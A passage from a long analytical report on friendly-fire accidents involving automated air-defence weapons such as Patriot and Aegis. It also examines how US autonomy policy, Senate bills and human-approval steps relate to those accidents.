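The Tomahawk and Brimstone changes addressed the same problem that Patriot had in 2003. Each weapon was designed for a war against the Soviet Union but was sent to places where most of what its sensors detected was not hostile. The US Navy and the RAF both recognized the problem without a fatal accident.

In the two gun accidents, the cause investigators identified seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths. The Japanese inquiry blamed an officer and the South African board blamed a pin, so neither gave its military a reason to take decisions away from a computer. Patriot's reviewers blamed both the automation and the training, and the restrictions on Patriot lasted far longer. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and navies and armies may have changed the settings on other guns without announcing it.

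| Weapon | Trigger | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Yugiri shot down a US A-6 in 1996 after an officer's early order | Halt to live firing in exercises; no known limit on automatic mode | Probably under five months |
| Oerlikon 35 mm gun | Burst killed nine soldiers in 2007 after a mechanical failure | Guns out of use; board recommended repairs and a redesign | Temporary, exact dates unclear; army kept the guns |
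| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Doubts about finding the right ship, and a shrinking mission | Navy withdrew it and planned to rebuild the missiles for land attack | From the 1990s; new anti-ship version in development in 2021 |
| Brimstone | Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan | Added laser mode, so a person picks the vehicle | Laser mode since 2008; autonomous mode used in 2011 and still offered |
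| Harop | Wish to hit radars that are switched off, and other silent targets | New weapon with an operator who picks the target and can abort | Still on sale in 2025, as was the autonomous Harpy |

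## Did accidents change the rules for autonomous weapons?

The Patriot restrictions and Brimstone changes each applied to one weapon, whereas a written policy can cover every weapon a military buys and stay in force when commanders move on. The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. Several of its provisions closely fit those accidents, but its lead drafter has not named them as its cause in published remarks. The directive also exempts weapons like Patriot from its strictest requirement, a review by senior officials.

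### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the US policy on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The Department of Defense replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023.

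The 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, though the Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies.

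The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. The Pentagon has continued this confusion, citing the directive in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

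The directive also requires realistic testing, including new tests after software changes, to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The Pentagon must reduce these to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its military objectives, but the directive sets no number. An official could call Patriot's 2003 record acceptable because one friendly aircraft was lost per 20,500 friendly flights, or unacceptable because two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

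Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before formal development and again before they enter service. Three officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon each time. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Outsiders can't tell how well this review works. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop (2023) later asked the Pentagon repeatedly about reviews under the new version, but the department did not answer.

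### How much the policy owes to Patriot

Paul Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In his preface to Hawley's 2017 report, he called the lessons of Patriot "vital" for understanding the role of people in automated weapons, but he did not write that the shootdowns had prompted the directive. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the revised directive, Scharre (2023) cites Patriot as an example of a weapon with several levels of autonomy.

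The directive's wording more strongly suggests that accidents influenced it. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, failures of human-machine interaction, degraded communications and software errors among the possible causes of failure. All four played some part in 2003, if overly broad criteria for identifying missiles count as a software error. But the list also included cyberattacks and tampering with suppliers, so the drafters may simply have been listing everything that could go wrong.

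The 2023 version fits the accidents even more closely:

| Problem in 2003 | Matching provision in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| An officer readied the launchers without realising that the computer would then fire | Controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs |
| The Army trained crews to trust the computer | Training must cover the limits of the system's autonomy, and the services must certify that operators can exercise judgment |
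| Crews used software designed for heavy attack in skies full of friendly aircraft | The services must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests |

The last match may not reflect Patriot's influence. Scharre describes the Pentagon research chief's role in this monitoring as new in 2023 and links it to the brittleness of AI. Hawley had already called Patriot's algorithms brittle, but people working on AI could have learned the same lesson without studying Patriot.

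Public concern about future weapons may also have influenced the 2012 directive. It appeared two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic released a report on the subject. That is too little time to draft and approve a Pentagon policy, so the report cannot have caused the directive, but the wider debate could have affected the drafting.

A similar rule also seems to predate the accidents. Hawley wrote in 2017 that air defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a comparable mandate based on Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. If his dates are right, that mandate was in force when Patriot shot down both aircraft. The accidents did not introduce the idea that people must control such weapons, though they may well have influenced what the drafters worried about.

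### The exemption for defensive weapons

The senior review does not apply to certain weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must be used against "materiel targets". Patriot has an automatic mode, so it cannot avoid review as a semi-autonomous weapon. But a Patriot battery guarding a base against ballistic missiles closely matches the wording of the defensive exemption.

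The limit to materiel would not have ruled out, as targets, either of the aircraft that Patriot shot down. Scharre explains that materiel means equipment, and his examples include aircraft, so a jet counts as materiel even with a crew aboard.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on human judgment, testing, training and legal review. Since 2023, the Pentagon's purchasing rules have also had to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A commander who wants to use the weapon outside the exempt roles needs specific approval. That requirement might have mattered near Karbala in 2003, where Patriot batteries were protecting an advancing division, which is hard to describe as the "static defense of installations". But a battery defending itself might still count as exempt if it qualifies as a platform with people aboard.

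Supporters of the exemption can first cite reaction time, but this is a poor reason to skip the senior review, which takes place before the weapon enters service. Reaction time does support giving such weapons an automatic mode, because Phalanx has only seconds to stop a missile and even Patriot crews may have too little time to ask a headquarters for permission.

A better argument is that the review could delay weapons that troops need for protection and that officials would approve anyway. Misunderstandings of the policy can also discourage useful work. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an Army colonel developing defences against drones who thought the policy forbade him to use autonomy, although the uses he had in mind were allowed and exempt from review.

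Long experience with automatic defensive weapons is another reason for senior officials to spend their time on less familiar ones. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons with supervised automatic modes by 2015. However, long service does not prove that a weapon is safe. Patriot had been in service for 19 years before it shot down the Tornado, and tests had already shown that it misclassified tracks.

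The remaining argument is that a crew is present and can shut the weapon down. This argument was stronger in 2012, when the exemption covered only weapons located with people, who could switch them off by hand if they malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the 2023 revision dropped this condition, so a networked weapon can now defend a base from somewhere else. The revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, without limiting them to urgent or mass attacks. A malfunctioning weapon is harder to stop from a distance, especially if the communications link fails too.

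The best argument against the exemption is the history of Patriot's software upgrades. Before a weapon enters service, the senior reviewers must verify that its training, controls and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. The Army had no such check on the PDB-6 upgrade. The independent evaluator found the training inadequate but judged that it had no authority to make anyone fix it. After 2012, the Army fielded PDB-8 despite another finding of inadequate training.

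A senior review would have given officials outside the Army the power to reject PDB-8. They might have approved it anyway, since it was at least as effective as the older version, or the deputy secretary might have waived the review. But they would have had to decide whether the crews were ready, which seems worth some delay for a weapon with Patriot's history. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the exemption for urgent purchases but require a review when a weapon has already hit friendly forces or its crews have repeatedly failed tests.

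### A person at the console

A review also needs a clear standard. The older requirement of "positive human control" was never clearly defined. Hawley writes that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used air defence systems, because little more than "a warm body" at the console would satisfy it.

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has a similar weakness. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the revised text does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crew defending a ship from a missile has less time to deliberate than one planning an attack on a building. But the Pentagon could still set a minimum for each type of weapon, such as how much time an operator must have to stop a shot.

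An "operator-supervised" weapon must be designed to let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Patriot might technically have met this requirement because its console had an abort command, even though the crew that shot down the F/A-18 had only seconds to use it.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international relations, take this criticism further in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems. They argue that decades of practice have lowered the standard of human control. As more of each engagement was automated, operators kept a formal role but often lost the understanding and time they needed to question the computer. Militaries continued to treat the weapons as being under human control, and in Bode and Watts's view the operator's small remaining role became an accepted standard that can carry over to newer weapons without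 anyone openly choosing it.

Patriot's early history supports this argument. The Army told units in 1984 not to use automatic mode, but by 2003 it was training crews to trust that mode. The exemption also fits the argument, because the Pentagon treated a familiar kind of weapon as needing less scrutiny even though human control of it had failed.

Later changes to Patriot are harder to fit into Bode and Watts's account. After 2003 the Army added Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's consent, and the Air Force kept the authority to approve shots. This made practice on Patriot stricter than the Pentagon's general policy, which would have allowed the system to remain automatic. Bode and Watts may still be right about air defence as a whole. Armies rarely disclose which modes they use, so it is hard to tell whether Patriot is typical.

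### Attempts to put human control into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so members of Congress tried in 2026 to put parts of it into law. The annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop an attack. The weapons would also need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

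Small Wars Journal reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would prohibit removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This would limit how far the update Trump ordered could loosen the policy. But a person can be in the kill chain without approving each shot. Going by the published descriptions, a supervised Patriot in automatic mode could probably meet the committee's requirements.

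Senator Adam Schiff proposed a stricter rule in a bill that would give a human commander the final say on any course of action by an autonomous weapon, according to Gizmodo. The bill would end automatic mode, even during a mass missile attack, if the commander had to approve every shot, but it would change much less if the commander only had to approve a whole defensive operation. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons. Its effect on Patriot would depend on whether a supervised weapon counts as fully autonomous.

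Friendly fire was at least an implied concern in this debate. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that rapidly updating the directive could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The committee's bill would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could have helped in 2003, when Patriot units in three countries saw false or anomalous tracks but did not share the information. It would depend on people reporting faults and on having enough staff to study them. The bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

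Congress had not settled the bill by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The committee's version would write the directive's review process into law. The exemption for defensive weapons would probably become law too, unless Congress changes the process first.

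## Does giving the decision back to people prevent friendly fire?

Giving the decision back to people prevents friendly fire only under certain conditions. Every rollback relies on people to refuse some of the bad shots a computer would have taken. But a person probably approved the Patriot shot that destroyed the Tornado in 2003, and people made the decision in several other mistaken shootdowns, including one that killed everyone on an airliner.

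The US Navy is a good test of whether leaving the decision to people prevents friendly fire, because its Aegis warships can fire as automatically as a Patriot battery, but the Navy prefers to let the crew decide.

### How Aegis divides the work

Aegis is the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and most of its destroyers. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's own missiles toward them. Sailors operate it from the combat information center.

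The automation consists of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. Each rule links a condition, such as a track's position, speed or IFF reply, to an action that the computer takes when a track meets it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, match these doctrines to Patriot's modes roughly as follows:

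| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| The computer picks out threats, and a person engages them | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

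The crew can switch on the three identification doctrines separately or together. A captain can therefore let the computer send IFF queries to everything in one area and clear weather clutter off the screens, but still leave every decision to fire to people. Under heavy attack, the captain can switch on Auto-Special and let the ship fire by itself.

Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, so Kahn and colleagues attribute the differences in their use to the Army and the Navy. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the automation is on. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty and instructed them to send as many friendly aircraft as possible to any aircraft that did not reply.

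When there was no time for that and the contact had not replied correctly, the manual's rule was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows this rule will treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder much as Patriot's software treated the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy's approach as a bias towards the human. That is accurate about who decides, but a person can apply a rule as mechanically as a computer does.

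The comparison cannot show which service makes fewer mistakes, because both have had only a few known accidents and neither publishes how often its crews considered a shot and held fire. A cruiser also has far more people to spare for identifying tracks than a Patriot battery with two soldiers at its consoles, so the Army could not simply copy the Navy's practice.

### Stark and Vincennes

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf, 14 months apart, show how a crew can go wrong in opposite directions.

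On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew had seen the aircraft coming but did not fire at it or at the missiles, and 37 sailors died. The Stark did not have Aegis, but its Phalanx gun might have engaged the missiles automatically if the crew had not left it on standby.

The attack on the Stark matters to any argument for human control, although it was not a case of friendly fire. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and the crew had no strong reason to expect an attack. People in that position tend to wait for better evidence, which usually protects friendly and neutral aircraft, but the Stark's crew did not get that evidence until the missiles were already in flight.

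The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had worked correctly, and its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

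The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. The crew also knew what had happened to the Stark, which probably made them quicker to see an attack, though nobody can measure how much. A crew determined to avoid a similar attack will accept weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and so will fire on more aircraft that pose no threat.

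Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. Their evidence, that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", doesn't establish this, because people under stress can fail to take in a reading without distrusting it.

The system may also have been partly to blame, even though its data was correct. In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that flaws in how the military develops software contributed to four accidents, including the Vincennes shootdown. A console can have an aircraft's correct altitude and still make it hard for a frightened operator to tell whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. If that happened here, a better display might have saved the airliner without changing who made the decision.

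On the Vincennes, however, the computer had the correct information, and the crew introduced the error when they passed the information to one another. The case counts against the view that a person is always the safer choice.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own side's jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the Navy had 36 more years of experience with Aegis. The ship was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

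Early on 22 December, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet had their hands on the ejection handle when they saw the other missile's motor burn out, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

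A person decided to fire. The captain believed the ship was firing at Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles like those that had attacked the strike group earlier. Several things that should have corrected this belief failed at about the same time.

The ship's IFF equipment had broken down intermittently during the deployment. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information center and did not know about the fault. When the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, the sailors treated the missing replies as evidence about the aircraft, although the fault was in the ship's equipment.

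Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been degraded for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems.

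The crew still had enough information to avoid the mistake. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, and judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to the ship. Speed may have been one of those data points, since an aircraft slows down to land on a carrier, unlike an attacking missile. Sailors at several levels missed the warning signs or did not speak up. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Automation bias therefore affected the decision even though people had full control of it.

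Poor preparation made all of this worse. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group whose air defence it was running. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. This surprised the captain, who called his superiors to raise his concern.

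A higher headquarters did not catch the error either. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of possible friendly fire spread. But the battle watch captain, who seems to have been on duty for the strike group's staff, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired its two missiles about a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second. Moving engagement authority from the cruiser to the carrier would probably not have helped that night.

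The investigation called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but it also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human failings in its short summary: too little training together, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Leaving out the equipment is hard to justify, because a working IFF system would probably have shown the jets as friendly regardless of the crew's teamwork.

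### Repair or rollback?

The Navy responded mainly with repairs. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including software that kept IFF from working properly with other equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy's training organisation for surface combat also started 15 initiatives.

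Neither measure changed who or what may fire, so neither is a rollback. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, and the redacted parts could contain a new restriction on engagement authority, but no official has mentioned one. The Navy also had no obvious rollback available, because a person had already made the decision to fire.

The Navy could have added a hold, for example by requiring a ship to test its IFF equipment before engaging an unknown track near its own carrier. Such a rule would have caught this error, but it would also have delayed the response to a real cruise missile, and the ship had been under attack by real ones.

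Navy commanders accepted more of the blame than Army commanders had after 2003. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, but The Washington Times notes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not establish whether his departure was for cause. The Navy confirmed that it had taken action against the operators involved but refused to disclose what it was.

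The Gettysburg incident is strong evidence that a human decision does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that the ship would have done better in automatic mode. A computer working without IFF replies might have fired at the same two jets, perhaps sooner, and at the third as well.

### The losses of 2026

American and allied forces lost more aircraft to their own side in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Early accounts of these losses point to human decisions, but no investigation had published formal findings by 6 December.

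On the morning of 2 March in Kuwait, which was still 1 March in Washington, three US F-15E fighters went down there. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. (CENTCOM is US Central Command.)

People familiar with the initial report later told The Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three, according to Binnie (2026) in *Iran conflict 2026*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. Binnie calls the claim uncorroborated. Central Command's wording suggests missiles fired from the ground, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences.

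On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they were Iranian pilots and took credit for the confusion. They claimed to have flown two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait at less than 50 feet and bombed an American camp. Their story is propaganda and may be exaggerated, but Central Command had also reported attacks by Iranian aircraft that day. If there were hostile jets over Kuwait, a Kuwaiti pilot had better reason to suspect a jet than the Patriot crews did in 2003, when no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

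Which account is right matters a great deal for judging the value of human control. If the fighter account is right, a pilot decided three times to fire on friendly aircraft, and nobody was relying on an automatic mode. If a ground battery fired, the mode its software was in could be the most important fact in the case. Official public sources have not settled which account is right. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists events from as late as September but still cites only Central Command's report from March.

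On 4 December a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters). The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces.

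Before that statement, The New York Times had reported that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, according to DeCamp's (2026) *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*. Central Command did not name the other aircraft or disclose whether it had fired. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The pilot may have ejected from an undamaged aircraft to escape a missile, as the crew of the second Super Hornet nearly did over the Red Sea.

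The Pentagon then adopted Central Command's wording as policy. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that it would call attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire." "There is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire," he wrote. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, does not settle whether the new term is meant to be more precise or to change how the Pentagon presents such accidents.

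The new term, "incorrect targeting", does not change who may fire, and it is less precise in ordinary English. It could equally describe the attack on Flight 655 or a bomb on the wrong building, and it no longer shows that the victims were on the attacker's own side. It could also make related cases harder to find in military records, because older reports use "friendly fire" or "fratricide".

### Why supervision fails

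If people make serious mistakes even when they decide for themselves, they have a harder job when a computer does most of the work and they only watch it.

Kahn and colleagues explain that people who rely too much on an automated system monitor both the system and the task less closely. Their clearest example is Tesla's Autopilot. Before the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, Tesla's president had tested it and reported that he kept missing his exits because he was absorbed in calls and emails. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

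The US road safety regulator later examined almost a thousand Autopilot crashes. Foreseeable driver misuse of the system appeared to have played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation that covered the update, so reminding people to pay attention may not work.

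Unlike soldiers, drivers get no formal training in these systems and have no officer watching them. But a driver has a changing road to look at, whereas an air defence crew may watch empty skies and friendly aircraft for weeks before it has to judge a single dangerous track.

Supervisors also lose touch with the process. A person who identifies every track by hand learns what normal traffic looks like and remembers where each aircraft came from. When a label looks odd, a supervisor who has only watched finished labels appear on a screen has to reconstruct all that, possibly in less than a minute.

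Automation has made flying much safer overall, but it has also left airline pilots with less practice for the rare moments when they must take over. In 2009 the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 became inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although a warning was sounding, and the aircraft crashed. Kahn and colleagues blame both human error and a design that flooded the pilots with alerts. They also describe a concern that pilots had become too dependent on automation.

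Finally, supervisors tend to believe the computer's label. Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine has not alerted them. Approving a shot at an aircraft that Patriot has mislabelled as a missile is an error of commission. The Gettysburg's crew assumed that the equipment was working and so did not look for the IFF fault, which is closer to an error of omission.

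A crew needs to doubt the computer's wrong labels more often than its right ones. Teaching crews to doubt the computer, as the Army did after 2003, is not enough, since the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe theirs.

### When a human step helps

A little arithmetic shows how good the crew has to be. Suppose that a share q of the tracks a computer labels hostile are really friendly. A crew that must approve each shot refuses a wrong label with probability c, but also refuses a right one with probability v. A mistaken shot does an amount of harm F, and a missed missile does an amount M. Requiring approval then reduces the total harm if:

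q × c × F > (1 − q) × v × M

or, rearranged:

c ÷ v > ((1 − q) ÷ q) × (M ÷ F)

If the crew approves everything, requiring its approval changes nothing. Patriot's share of wrong labels in 2003 was 2 in 11, or 4.5 right labels for every wrong one. At that rate, if approving a wrong label and refusing a right one do equal harm, the crew must be more than 4.5 times as likely to refuse a wrong label as a right one for its review to reduce total harm.

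The required ratio depends heavily on the threat. If a missed ballistic missile does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the ratio rises to 450. A crew that caught 90% of the wrong labels would then do more harm than good if it let through more than one real missile in 500. For an anti-radiation missile aimed at an empty radar, a miss might do only a tenth as much harm as a mistaken shot. The ratio then falls to 0.45, and even a crew that refused shots at random would do more good than harm.

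These are illustrations, since nobody has published c or v for a real crew. But they suggest that a military should not treat human approval as equally valuable against every kind of target.

More time helps a crew find wrong labels, but a missile that lands while the crew is still checking counts as a miss, so a long delay raises v as well as c. Independent information is more useful because it can raise c and lower v together. A working IFF system, a second radar or a pilot who can see the target gives the crew grounds to reject a wrong label or accept a right one. Training determines whether the crew uses this information and whether a junior sailor who notices a problem will interrupt the captain.

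The failures differed from case to case. The Stark's crew had seen the jet coming but was not ready for an attack from an aircraft it did not regard as an enemy. The Vincennes's crew had the right information but was in a battle and could not spare enough attention to read it correctly. On the Gettysburg, the outside checks had broken down, the new shift did not know they had, and the crew had barely worked with the strike group. Any account of what went wrong over Kuwait and Hormuz will be guesswork until the investigations are public.

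A larger team did not make up for these gaps. The identification team on an Aegis ship ought to catch errors that one tired operator would miss. But on the Gettysburg, five more sailors at the consoles would have seen the same unknown contacts, and they might have helped less than one sailor who knew about the IFF fault.

Cases in which a human step prevented friendly fire are harder to find, partly because a crew that correctly holds fire leaves no wreckage and usually prompts no investigation. A list of known accidents therefore makes people look less reliable than they are. In the best Patriot example, a battery in 2003 had time to check the flight data and held its fire on the other F/A-18. Something stopped the Gettysburg's crew from firing at the third Super Hornet, but public reports do not establish whether it was a person's judgment.

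Americans for Responsible Innovation blames brittle and opaque systems on design rather than operators, and argues that "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed" once a weapon enters service. This is a good reason for a military to examine displays and controls before buying them. An operator cannot check a label against data that the console does not show, and refitting a fleet is expensive, judging by the Navy's $55 million bill.

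But commanders can also reduce the risk with a weapon they already have. The Navy could have kept the Gettysburg with its strike group for more than seven of those 45 days and made sure that each new shift learned which equipment was broken. Briefing each shift would have taken almost no effort, and a crew that knew its IFF was faulty would have had much less reason to assume that an aircraft giving no IFF response was an enemy.

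## What happens to restrictions under heavy attack?

Under heavy attack, the authority to fire can pass down to a small crew, and the US Air Force has publicly endorsed one such case. There is much weaker evidence that attacks also make militaries switch from approving each shot to automatic mode. It comes mostly from unnamed analysts who described air defence in the Gulf during the 2026 war with Iran. Ukrainian Patriot crews, who have fought under missile attack since 2023, reportedly keep more of the firing under human control than Gulf crews do.

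### Al Udeid, June 2025

On the evening of 23 June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. American and Qatari Patriot crews defended it. Three days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history (Altman 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*).

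Most people and aircraft had already left the base. Two American batteries stayed with about 44 soldiers, the oldest a 28-year-old captain. Caine described the tactical director as a first lieutenant, aged 25 or 26, who was "the sole person responsible to defend this base" (Fox News, 2025). Higher headquarters ordered the crews to point their launchers north. Soldiers outside then turned a key that passed control of the missiles to the lieutenant in the command vehicle, who could expect to have about two minutes to succeed or fail.

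By Bertuccelli's rough timings, a crew needs 50 to 100 seconds of the two minutes available to get from detection to launch. That leaves 20 to 70 seconds to ask headquarters for permission to fire at the first missile. President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14. One officer approving 14 tracks separately in 120 seconds would have had less than nine seconds for each.

In a September 2025 doctrine note, the Air Force concluded that the engagement had validated "delegated engagement authority" and praised autonomous execution under established rules. Yet in 2003 it had taken away Patriot crews' authority to fire, and by Hawley's account it still held that authority in 2017. Al Udeid suggests that commanders can now return it when they expect an attack, though they may have had a classified plan for this all along.

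Delegating authority to a crew does not necessarily mean using automatic mode, however. With full authority, the lieutenant could have approved every launch in semi-automatic mode or put the software in automatic mode and watched it fire. The Air Force's wording fits both cases, since "autonomous" may only mean that the crew acted without its headquarters.

Caine did not say which mode the soldiers used. He said they had "only seconds to make complex decisions", which sounds as if people approved the shots, but generals also talk this way about crews who supervise a computer. The turn of the key does not show which mode it was either. Near Karbala in 2003, readying the launchers set off a shot because the software was in automatic mode, and nobody outside the military can tell whether the same would have happened at Al Udeid.

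The attack was also an easy test of delegation. The crews had hours of warning and knew roughly where the missiles would come from. Few friendly aircraft were around, so the crews had little chance to shoot one down, the mistake for which Patriot is notorious. When no friendly aircraft are flying, almost every hostile label is correct, and a headquarters has few bad shots to veto. In 2003, coalition aircraft were constantly flying over the batteries, so the Air Force's two positions contradict each other less than they seem to.

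Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one hit on the base, although nobody was hurt. The hit is weak evidence about delegating firing authority, since a crew waiting for permission would probably have let more missiles through.

### One second to think

Ukraine received its first Patriot batteries in April 2023 and has used them mainly against Russian ballistic missiles. Dmytro, an operator who was in the crew that first shot down a Russian Kinzhal missile, says in hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile* that his team has no more than 10 seconds between a warning and being ready to engage. It may have to turn the radar within five. "Sometimes we launch as soon as the system locks on," he said. "You've got maybe one second to think."

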